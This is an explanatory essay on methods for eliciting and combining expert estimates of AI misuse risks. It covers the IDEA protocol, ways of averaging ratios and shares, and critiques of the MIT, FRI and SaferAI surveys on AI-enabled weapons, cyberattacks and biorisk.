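In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of starfish that divers would count on one reef. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, and 58 people completed both rounds. Data later became available for 13 of the questions.

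Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups' averages also became more accurate, though the gains were small. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards.

Some of the largest improvements came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant changed an estimate from 60 starfish per survey tow to 0.6, which was much closer to the true figure of 0.14. Two questions turned out to be ambiguous even though the agencies that collected the data had checked the wording.

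In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect when 25 people, mostly psychologists, predicted whether 25 published findings would hold up in a repeat study. After discussion, 254 judgments improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. The improvements averaged 13 percentage points and the declines averaged 11.

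Hanea and colleagues used IDEA in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Most participants became more accurate after discussion, and those who commented more had better scores. Participants also narrowed their ranges after discussion, but those with narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate. An analyst therefore shouldn't treat a panel's growing confidence as evidence that it is right.

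None of the three studies had a comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the question a second time. Their questions also had answers that were already known or could be checked within months. For misuse scenarios, the best reason to expect discussion to help is that it exposes misreadings, which can distort a ratio whether or not anyone learns the true answer.

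### Averaging ratios and averaging shares

The analyst combines the experts' ratios by taking their geometric mean, because the arithmetic mean can favour a different scenario depending on how the interviewer words the question. Suppose one expert says that A is 4 times as likely as B, and another says that it is a quarter as likely. These answers are opposites, so a fair summary would favour neither scenario. The arithmetic mean of 4 and 1/4 is 2.125, which favours A. If the interviewer had asked how many times as likely B is as A, the answers would have been 1/4 and 4, and the same mean would have favoured B. The geometric mean, √(4 × 1/4), is 1 either way. With more experts, the analyst calculates it by averaging the logarithms of their ratios and converting the result back into a ratio.

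The arithmetic mean is still useful when B is an anchor scenario with a known frequency. If B happens 0.001 times a year, the two experts put A at 0.004 and 0.00025 times a year. Someone who trusts them equally should expect A to happen 0.002125 times a year, which is 2.125 times the frequency of B. If A were the known anchor instead, the same reasoning would make B 2.125 times as frequent as A. Without a firm anchor, the arithmetic mean depends on whether the interviewer asked for the ratio of A to B or of B to A.

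Taking the arithmetic mean of the experts' ratios can also make consistent experts look inconsistent. Suppose the first expert gives A:B = 4 and B:C = 1/4, the second gives 1/4 and 4, and both say that A and C are equally likely. The arithmetic means are 2.125 for A:B, 2.125 for B:C and 1 for A:C, but the first two imply that A is about 4.5 times as likely as C. The geometric means are all 1, so they are consistent with each other.

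The choice of rule is less clear for shares. If one expert divides the total 90/10 between A and B and the other divides it 50/50, the average shares are 70% and 30%, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. Averaging the logarithms of the experts' ratios, 9 and 1, instead gives 3 to 1.

Averaging shares keeps the total at 100%, and a route's pooled share doesn't depend on how finely the list divides it. Suppose A consists of attacks on two kinds of target. The first expert gives them 80% and 10%, and the second gives them 10% and 40%. The averages are 45% and 25%, which add up to 70%, the same as the average for A undivided. If the analyst instead takes the geometric mean for each kind of target and for B, then adds the two kinds together, A comes out 2.2 times as likely as B, compared with 3 times when A is undivided.

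Averaging log ratios keeps the comparison between A and B independent of the other routes on the list. Suppose the analyst adds C, to which the first expert gives 10% and the second gives 80%. Neither expert changes their mind about A relative to B, so the first now gives A 81% and B 9%, and the second gives each 10%. The ratio of the average shares rises from 2.3 to 4.8, because the second expert, who considers A and B equally likely, now gives them a much smaller share of the total. The geometric mean of the ratios is still 3.

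A developer choosing between safeguards against A and B would usually want the geometric mean, because adding C to the list shouldn't affect the choice. Someone who wants to know the chance that a catastrophe would come by route A needs the average share. With the geometric mean, a single expert who answers 0% reduces a route's share to zero. If nine experts give a route 10% and one gives it 0%, the average share is 9% but the geometric mean is zero. The interviewer should ask anyone who answers 0% for the largest share they would consider plausible.

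### Voting cycles and hidden camps

If experts only rank the scenarios, the obvious way to combine their rankings is a majority vote on each pair, but the results can form a cycle. Suppose three experts rank scenarios A, B and C, from most to least likely, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, although each expert's own ranking is consistent. If the analyst holds a vote on one pair and then a second vote between the winner and the remaining scenario, the remaining scenario always wins.

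Analysts often use medians because one extreme answer has little effect on them, but medians can produce the same circle. Suppose each of the three experts considers their first-ranked scenario twice as likely as their second and four times as likely as their third. The median ratios then make A twice as likely as B, B twice as likely as C, and C twice as likely as A. The geometric means make all three equally likely, which is reasonable because the three rankings cancel out.

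A pooled ranking can be free of cycles and still hide a split in the panel. In this invented example, six experts rank the scenarios A, C, B and four rank them B, C, A:

| Scenario | Rank given by six experts | Rank given by four experts | Average rank | Experts who put it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 60% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0% |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 40% |

A developer that assigned its two teams by average rank would put them on A and C, even though four experts think B is the most likely scenario and none think C is.

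Pooled ratios can hide the same split. Suppose each of the six experts says that A is 10 times as likely as B, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and each of the other four says the reverse. Taking the geometric means of the best guesses, the lower limits and the upper limits separately gives a pooled ratio of 1.6, with a range from 0.32 to 7.9 that contains none of the ten experts' best guesses.

Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by running a simulation many times and drawing all the values in each run from one randomly chosen expert. This produces a *mixture* of the experts' views that still shows both camps. If each expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the mixture here gives a 59% chance that A is more likely than B. It gives a 9% chance that their likelihoods are within a factor of two of each other, whereas a single bell curve fitted to the pooled range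 would give 39%.

The analyst can use the same runs to estimate the probability that each route ranks first, by counting how often it does. A useful report would give these probabilities beside the pooled ratio and plot every expert's answer, so that readers can see whether the experts fall into camps. The analyst should also state that the probabilities assume every expert is equally likely to be right. Some analysts instead give more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers.

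### Why do experts disagree?

If half a panel answers 10 and the other half answers 1/10, the analyst should find out why before combining the numbers. Sometimes the experts have understood the question differently. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, call this artificial disagreement, and they used three Delphi rounds partly to reduce it. They note that some could remain in their survey because two of their risk categories overlap and experts may have imagined different paths to the same level of harm. Discussion can resolve this kind of disagreement completely, because the panel only has to agree on what the question means. If the panel can't agree on one meaning, the analyst should split the question in two.

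Experts can also agree on the question but disagree about the facts. Discussion helps if one of them has evidence that the others lack. In the reef study, one participant lowered an estimate after learning that the reef was further south than they had thought. When nobody has the missing fact, discussion can at least identify it. Two experts whose ratios for A and B differ by a factor of 100 may find that they agree about everything except how many groups would attempt B. Murray and colleagues suggest looking for the disagreements that most affect the final risk estimate, because further research would be most valuable there.

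Some disagreements persist because an expert can't share their evidence. A former intelligence officer may know about attackers' plans from classified reports, and a developer's employee may have seen confidential records of attempted misuse. The other experts can't examine this evidence, so they must either trust the expert's estimate or ignore it. Hanea and colleagues say it is still unknown whether discussion works as well in groups whose members guard information.

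An interviewer could ask experts who hold private evidence for two answers, one based only on public information and one based on everything they know. The difference would show how much the private evidence matters without revealing what it is, although even that number could be too sensitive to share. Alternatively, experts with access to the same secrets could form a separate panel, and the report could publish their pooled answer beside the main one.

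Every kind of averaging can also give the wrong answer when experts have private evidence. Suppose two experts would give even odds on whether A is more likely than B, based on public information alone. One has seen classified reports that raise the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of A, and the other has seen company records that do the same. If the two sources are independent, together they support odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, but averaging the experts' answers gives only 75%. If both experts had relied on the same report, 75% would be correct. The analyst therefore has to ask what each answer is based on.

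Experts are unlikely to resolve differences in general outlook, such as how fragile they think society is, in an afternoon's discussion, since both groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament barely changed their views over four months. Reporting both views is more honest than pressing experts to agree.

### Choosing a panel

When all experts' answers are weighted equally, the pooled answer depends partly on who accepted the invitation. If specialists in cyberattacks rate scenario A highly and specialists in biological weapons rate scenario B highly, adding two more experts from either group will change the result. The analyst can reduce this effect by fixing the mix of specialists before recruiting anyone and by reporting each field's answers separately.

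Credentials are a poor guide to who will judge well. Hemming and colleagues found no important link between accuracy and either years of experience or self-rated expertise. When participants recommended experts, they named more than twice as many men as women, yet men's 80% ranges contained the truth only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for women's. This is a reason to recruit beyond the best-known names, though the study doesn't show that anyone could judge misuse scenarios, since most participants had some relevant background. Murray and colleagues also include superforecasters in the discussion to question the specialists' reasoning.

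A panel doesn't need to be large. In the reef study, groups of five to nine people did as well as all 58 participants combined. Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people because some will drop out.

Shared sources may be one reason why larger panels add so little. Suppose each expert's error on the logarithmic scale has variance s², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of c. The average of n experts' answers then has the variance

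s² × (1 + (n − 1) × c) ÷ n

If a typical expert is wrong by a factor of 10 and the experts' errors are independent, the average of ten experts is typically wrong by a factor of 2.1. If the correlation between their errors (c) is 0.5, perhaps because everyone has read the same few reports, the average of ten is typically wrong by a factor of 5.5, and the average of a hundred by 5.1. Adding one expert who relies on different evidence to the first ten would help more than adding ninety who have read the same reports.

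Discussion could make experts' errors more alike if people conform under pressure. Hanea and colleagues found about the same dependence between participants' answers before and after discussion, and in the reef study people tended to stick to their first estimates rather than follow the group. But members of a misuse panel may be one another's colleagues, competitors or regulators, and so may have more reason to care what the others think. In a face-to-face IDEA session, they may have to reveal which first estimate was theirs, and only the second is strictly anonymous. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* describes a version that keeps the scores anonymous in both rounds. Analysts should also publish the first-round answers and ask experts to give a reason for every change. If the second-round answers move towards the group's average and nobody can name a new fact or a misreading they corrected,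 the experts may have conformed.

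## What have experts said when asked to compare AI misuse risks?

There seems to be no published study in which experts compared AI misuse routes by pairwise ratios or divided a total among several of them. The 2021 survey of AI researchers came close, but it listed misuse as a single option. Researchers at MIT, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and SaferAI have mostly asked for absolute estimates, which an analyst can divide to get ratios. These ratios are less reliable the more the two questions differ, and they often differ in who answered them or in what counted as a catastrophe.

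### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and held three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks from AI, from discrimination to environmental harm, and each expert rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage in another area such as privacy or democracy.

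The experts divided points among levels of harm within each risk, whereas a split-fraction question would have had them divide points among the risks. An expert could therefore give "catastrophic" 30 points for every risk on the list. The researchers then ranked the risks using the averages.

One of the 24 risks, "weapons and cyberattacks", covers the use of AI to develop digital, chemical, biological, nuclear or autonomous weapons, or to cause mass harm with weapons. All three scenarios in the running example fall into this category, so we can't tell from the study whether experts consider A more likely than B. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category ranges from states' weapons programmes to individuals misusing widely available tools. They kept it broad because using finer categories would have overburdened the experts.

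The 84 experts who rated this risk gave it, on average, a 21.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards against AI risks. Their average was 12% if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average level of harm, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

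| Risk | Raters | Average level of harm | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

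"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or goals that conflict with people's. This category overlaps with weapons, since help with a biological weapon could belong in either. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

The five risks have nearly the same average level of harm, and this average is a poor guide to expected harm. The study's scale counts each level as one step, although "substantial" harm stops at 99 deaths and "severe" harm at a million. False information averages only 0.05 below weapons and cyberattacks, which are 1.6 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is a more useful measure for someone who cares mainly about mass deaths.

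The intervals show how much the averages might have changed with a different sample of experts. If the groups of raters were independent, the 8.2-point gap between weapons and false information would be about twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance alone. The 3-point gap between weapons and power centralization could easily be due to chance.

The 84 people who rated weapons were not the same group as the 80 who rated power centralization, so each person's errors don't reliably cancel in a ratio of the two averages. If weapons specialists are more easily alarmed than specialists in economic power, that will look like a difference between the risks. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so an analyst could calculate a separate ratio for each expert who rated both risks.

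The effect of mitigations is a better comparison, because each expert rated a risk both with and without them. Mitigations lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe by about the same number of percentage points for weapons (9) as for competitive dynamics (10). The relative reduction was smaller for weapons (43%) than for competitive dynamics (58%), which suggests that the raters considered weapons harder to deal with. That interpretation is shaky, though, because the survey did not define the mitigations, and raters for different risks may have pictured different policies.

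### The "top three" question

The MIT researchers asked one question that required a direct comparison. All 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that they were most concerned would cause harm over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality were each chosen by 21.6%. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5%.

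Weapons got about twice as many votes as expected by chance, but only about nine more people chose it than chose power centralization. The votes also ranked the risks differently from the harm ratings. The category of disinformation, surveillance and influence came third in the vote but wasn't among the five risks rated most harmful. Overreliance on AI came eighth in the vote and twentieth by level of harm.

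Part of the difference must come from who answered, because people voted on risks outside their own field. Part may come from the word "concerned", which could refer to likelihood, harm, or something else. One expert said they chose loss of human agency partly because they expected others to neglect it. That is a sensible reason for concern, but it doesn't indicate how likely the risk is.

The way the list grouped risks probably also affected the results. It offered three categories to experts worried about online falsehoods (false information, loss of a shared reality, and disinformation) but only one obvious category for weapons of every kind. If the researchers had listed cyberattacks and biological weapons separately, each would presumably have received some of the weapons votes, and power centralization might have come first.

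### What did the raters count?

An average of 21% for a single category within five years is surprisingly high, and the experts' written comments suggest one reason. An expert commenting on weapons and cyberattacks wrote that attacks involving AI already do more than $20 billion of damage a year, and called this the catastrophic level. This expert was adding up losses from many ordinary attacks, which at $20 billion a year come to $100 billion over five years, rather than considering a single disaster.

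The definition seems to allow that reading. After testing the survey on six people, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already exceeded $10 billion *a year*. Anterola and colleagues used a central estimate of $500 billion a year for the global cost of cybercrime. At that rate, attacks involving AI would cross the new threshold by causing just 4% of the damage.

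A few raters who took this view could have raised the average a lot. Suppose one in five answered 100% because they were adding up losses, and the rest answered 1% because they imagined a single attack that kills a million people. The average would be 20.8%, almost exactly the published figure, although nobody gave an answer anywhere near it. These numbers are invented, and the true mix of readings may be quite different, but a split like this is consistent with the published average.

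Vasco Grilo raised a related objection in response to the forum post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, in which Slattery (2026), a co-author of the study, announced it. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not only AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks, and may simply have become associated with them because people are building it into everything. An archived copy of the discussion contains no reply.

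Grilo's objection is a good one because the survey doesn't include a world without AI for comparison. Raters assumed either that nobody added safeguards or that companies and governments made some effort, but people use AI in both cases. The 21% may therefore include attacks that would have happened anyway, so it can't be treated as uplift from AI.

Saeri and colleagues address some other criticisms in their paper. They accept that their experts are not forecasters with a track record, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own field. They chose specialists because telling 24 risks apart takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but a weaker one of the absolute levels of the estimates. They describe their averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated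 frequencies.

The study's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less cautious. It argues that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. That argument holds only if the 10% is roughly accurate as a frequency. A safety regulator applying such a limit would first want to know whether the raters meant one disaster or five years of accumulated fraud and theft.

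Combining the categories' probabilities can also be misleading. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new mitigations. If these risks were separate and independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. The researchers warn against attributing this figure to the experts, because the experts were never asked for a combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

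### AI's share of global catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, which the institute defines as more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end.

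The panel gave separate estimates for two possible futures. In the "slow" one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers for an AI-related catastrophe were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
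| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

FRI summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which fits the two later dates but not 2030. The estimates cover every way AI might cause such a disaster, including accidents and systems that escape human control, so they don't measure the risk from misuse separately.

FRI also asked for the probability of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. It then calculated AI's share of the total risk by dividing each respondent's figure for AI by their figure for all causes. Among experts, the median share for this century was 67% if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Each share comes from one person's answers about the same threshold and period, so errors common to both answers cancel.

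Calculating the ratio for each person matters because dividing one group median by another can mislead. Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 12%, and the chance of any catastrophe at 10%, 12% and 40%. Their individual ratios are 10%, 83% and 30%, so the median ratio is 30%. Dividing the median chance of an AI catastrophe by the median chance of any catastrophe gives 83%. In the LEAP results for rapid progress, the two methods happen to agree. The medians for 2100 were 10% and 15%, which give a ratio of about 67%.

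The written explanations show that respondents disagreed partly about what counts as an AI-related catastrophe. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every possible route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Others saw large risks that don't depend on AI. Grilo had the same problem with the MIT figures.

### Smaller disasters and their causes

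In the same survey, FRI asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

Experts and superforecasters also said what they thought would cause it, which is the closest the survey comes to comparing routes. They most often expected AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponization of AI. The FRI summary gives this order without shares, so we can't tell from it how far cyberattacks lead deliberate weaponization.

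The threshold favours cyberattacks because an event qualifies with $100 billion in damage even if nobody dies, and a cyberattack can cause financial damage more easily than deaths. If the threshold were 10,000 deaths with no financial alternative, deliberate weaponization would probably rank higher. The list also includes both misuse and accidents, and it has a separate entry for "cyberattacks" alongside a broader category that could include them. An expert thinking of a deliberate attack on a power grid could therefore have counted it under at least two categories.

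FRI also asked about ordinary cybercrime. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025. The median expert expects them to report $46 billion for 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, or 1.5 times as much, if it is rapid. Rapid progress raises expected cybercrime losses by a much smaller factor than it raises the chance of a global catastrophe. The experts may think that AI matters most for extreme events, but the catastrophe question covers far more than crime, and fraud losses have less room to rise twelvefold in five years.

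FRI had already collected estimates of biological risk that come closer to measuring uplift. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) describes a survey in which 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist's estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a leading team of virologists on a demanding test. If safeguards on AI models and on the sale of synthetic DNA were also strengthened, it fell back to 0.4%.

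The fivefold increase is also a ratio that the researchers calculated from absolute answers. But the same people answered both questions about the same kind of event, so the ratio is more trustworthy than either percentage. The survey covered only one type of harm. Comparing biological, chemical and cyber misuse would require asking the specialists matching questions about all three.

### How much of the gap comes from thresholds?

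Set side by side, the MIT and FRI figures seem to describe different worlds.

| Estimate | What counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable harm of another kind | To September 2030 | 21% (average) |
| FRI, AI-related catastrophe | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 | 0.08% slow, 1% rapid (medians) |
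| FRI, harm event caused by AI | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | By 2031 | About 16% (calculated) |
| FRI, human-caused epidemic with advanced AI | Over 100,000 deaths | Any five years | About 7% (calculated) |

The third figure is the median chance of an event by 2050 (62%) multiplied by the chance that it happens by 2031 if it happens at all (25%). The fourth is 1.5% a year converted into a five-year probability. Both are approximate, particularly the third, because the product of two medians may not equal the median expert's own estimate.

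The MIT average is 21 times the rapid-progress estimate for a global catastrophe and about 260 times the slow-progress one. But FRI's threshold is the death of 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, which is about 800 times MIT's threshold. This difference alone would explain the smaller gap if each tenfold increase in deaths made an event about three times rarer, and the larger gap if it made an event about seven times rarer. Both assumptions are plausible, but nobody has the data to check them for AI.

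FRI's own answers test this better, since one panel judged both a low threshold and a high one. Raising the threshold from 50 deaths or $100 billion to 10% of humanity lowers the estimate from about 16% to between 0.08% and 1%, a factor of roughly 16 to 190. That accounts for most of the difference between the two organisations. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about earlier forecasting tournaments, where estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 applied to catastrophes with some 800 million deaths.

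However, different thresholds don't fully explain the differences between the estimates. The MIT raters gave 21% to one category of risk, with a minimum of a million deaths or $100 billion. FRI's experts gave about 16% to AI-caused events of every kind, with the same financial threshold and a minimum of only 50 deaths. The MIT figure is higher even though it covers a narrower range of events and has a higher death threshold.

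Several differences between the studies tend to make the MIT estimates higher than FRI's. The MIT definition includes harm to privacy, rights and democracy, and it lets raters add up losses over five years, whereas FRI asked about an event. The MIT raters were specialists in the risk they rated, while FRI's panel was broader. The MIT study also reports averages, which a minority of very high answers can raise, while FRI reports medians. If three-quarters of a panel say 5% and the rest say 69%, the average is 21% and the median is 5%.

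The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest, but neither supports saying "experts put the risk of AI weapons at 21%" without also giving the definition used. Saeri and colleagues say their results are consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This standard is loose, because an estimate of 21% would meet it even if the true figure were 2.1%.

### SaferAI's workshop on cyberattacks

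SaferAI's researchers asked a narrower question, about how much a model's test results should change an estimate of attackers' success. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop about criminals who attack a large company. The researchers focused on one step of the attack and told the experts that criminals complete it 25% of the time without AI, a figure supplied by forecasters in another study.

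The experts then looked at five problems from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity test problems. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each problem, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with a model that could solve that problem but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five to discuss the answers and two and a half to revise them.

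The experts estimated 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest problems. These estimates are 1.2–1.4 times and 1.6–2.6 times the 25% baseline, respectively. The experts did not state these ratios, but their task was close to a relative judgment because they all started from the same baseline and only had to decide how far to move from it.

Giving every expert the same baseline has the advantages and drawbacks of an anchor scenario. The experts could not disagree about the baseline, so the spread of their answers reflects their views of AI. But if the stated baseline was 25% and the true one is 5%, an expert who answered "35%" may have meant "ten points higher", "1.4 times as high" or "a bit over a third", and each calls for a very different correction. An interviewer who wants a ratio should ask for one explicitly.

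The panel was also small. SaferAI invited twenty people, eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded the responses of two experts who had misinterpreted the question and describe large disagreement among the others. By late 2025 one of Anthropic's models was solving more than half of the Cybench problems, so the range for stronger models may already be more relevant than the lower range.

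The question left out how many criminals would try and how much damage they would do. It was also limited to criminals who could use all of the model's abilities, either because they had bypassed its safeguards or because they had their own copy. The workshop's results therefore apply only to uplift at one step, given that access, and don't measure how likely criminals are to get it.

### Nine experts, one scenario

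Later in 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues) applied SaferAI's full method to nine cyberattack scenarios. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable state agencies, and the targets from small companies to critical infrastructure. The paper measures all harm in dollars, so even the two infrastructure scenarios don't match scenario A in the running example, which requires an attack that kills at least 100 people.

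Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, in which a criminal group extorts money from a small company. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They gave two rounds of estimates, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds. The questions again depended on which test problems a model could solve, but the experts also estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes and the damage per attack.

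The experts disagreed much more about these quantities than about probabilities of success. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the test problems became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that experts may really be unsure how a much more capable model would affect the number of attacks, or that the pattern may be a side effect of the scale, since probabilities, unlike quantities, are capped at 1.

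As an example of the second explanation, if criminals already succeed at a step 25% of the time, experts can estimate at most a fourfold increase from AI, since the rate cannot exceed 100%. But one expert might expect AI to bring in amateurs and estimate a twentyfold increase in the number of attackers, while another expects no newcomers and estimates no change. The two could agree closely on every step of the attack and still differ by a factor of 20 on expected harm.

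Developers' tests mostly concern the probability that attacks succeed, which the experts disagreed about least. How many people will attack, and how often, depends on motives and criminal markets, and a panel of nine technical specialists may not be the right group to estimate it. Adding people who study offenders might narrow the final range more than adding another cybersecurity expert.

Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had ignored the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts also varied in how consistently they gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's, with correlations between distance and width running from 0.08 to 0.8. Outlying answers with narrow ranges were therefore not unusual, and a narrow range is no reason to give an expert more weight.

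### Uplift across the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues compared all nine scenarios using estimates from simulated experts, which are language models instructed to answer as cybersecurity specialists. By these estimates, the best AI models of late 2025 raise the expected annual loss in seven scenarios. The largest relative increase is in the scenario where amateurs deceive a company's staff by email. The increases follow no consistent pattern by attacker skill, so the results don't support the view that AI mainly helps either beginners or experts.

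In some scenarios the increase comes mostly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others mostly from a higher chance of success or greater damage. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. For extortion, AI clearly increases the number of criminals who target small companies but hardly changes the number who target large ones. A developer who tested only whether a model makes an attack more likely to succeed would miss much of the uplift in some of these scenarios.

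The researchers selected only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the finding of uplift in seven out of nine doesn't apply to cyberattacks in general. It would be more surprising if most of the selected scenarios showed no uplift.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and extortion of large companies, the expected loss falls with current AI. The simulated experts argued that today's tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The researchers think the fall is also partly due to the simulated experts often giving much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's.

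An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is between $1 million and $30 million, with a best guess of $2 million. The researchers calculate expected damage by adding the two ends of the range to four times the best guess and dividing by six, which gives $6.5 million. With AI, the best guess rises to $2.5 million, but the range narrows to between $1.5 million and $3.5 million, so the expected damage is $2.5 million. The expected damage has fallen by more than half even though the best guess has risen by a quarter.

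An error of this kind could also change the ranking of scenarios where AI does raise the expected loss, and it would be harder to notice there because the result would look plausible. The researchers call the results illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions for now. They argue that the numbers are still worth publishing because specialists can point to the particular estimate they dispute, which they can't do with a label such as "high risk".

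## How many questions can an expert answer well?

SaferAI's researchers asked human experts about only one of their nine cyberattack scenarios and used language models to compare all nine. They did this because of the *elicitation burden*, which is the number and difficulty of the judgments each expert has to make and the time they take. A method that works for three routes can become impractical for twenty-four, the number of risks in the MIT study.

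### Counting the answers

Comparing every pair of n routes takes n(n − 1)/2 answers. The table gives the number of answers each of several designs needs, and roughly how long 24 routes would take at two minutes per answer.

| Design | 3 routes | 9 routes | 24 routes | Time for 24 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ratio for every pair | 3 | 36 | 276 | 9 hours 12 minutes |
| Full ranking by choices, at most | 3 | 21 | 89 | 2 hours 58 minutes |
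| Most and least likely route against all others | 3 | 15 | 45 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Fewest ratios that link all routes | 2 | 8 | 23 | 46 minutes |
| Split fractions | 2 | 8 | 23 | 46 minutes |

Asking for only the 23 ratios needed to link all 24 routes takes 46 minutes, compared with more than nine hours for every pair, but it leaves no way to check whether the expert's answers are consistent. Split fractions also require 23 answers, but each is harder because the expert must keep all 24 routes in mind and may have to revise earlier shares to make room for a later one.

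To build a full ranking, the interviewer adds one route at a time. The expert compares the new route with the one in the middle of the current list, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until its place is clear. Each comparison should take less than two minutes, because the expert only has to pick the more likely route, not estimate a ratio. However, a ranking doesn't show how much more likely one route is than the next.

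The third design is a method that Rezaei published in 2015. The expert picks the most likely route and the least likely one, then compares each of them with all the others. *Filling in pattern designs for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (Bozóki, Szádoczki and Tekile, 2020) describes this as filling in two complete rows of the table of ratios. In a lighter version, the interviewer shows four routes at a time, and the expert only has to name the most and least likely. Those two choices settle the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the two middle routes undecided.

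### Four hundred numbers for one scenario

The SaferAI design is much heavier than any of these for a single scenario. In the extortion scenario that human experts assessed, Murray and colleagues had ten factors to estimate, such as the number of attackers or the chance of completing one step. Each expert estimated every factor for five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 estimates. Each estimate took four numbers, because the researchers used the four-step question, and there were two rounds:

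10 factors × 5 levels × 4 numbers × 2 rounds = 400 numbers

The experts also had to write down their reasons. In SaferAI's earlier workshop, experts had ten minutes per estimate, not counting discussion. At that pace, 50 estimates would take more than eight hours. If all nine scenarios were the same size, one expert would have to supply 3,600 numbers. The true counts may be lower, because the researchers dropped some factors and don't make clear whether the ten factors include them.

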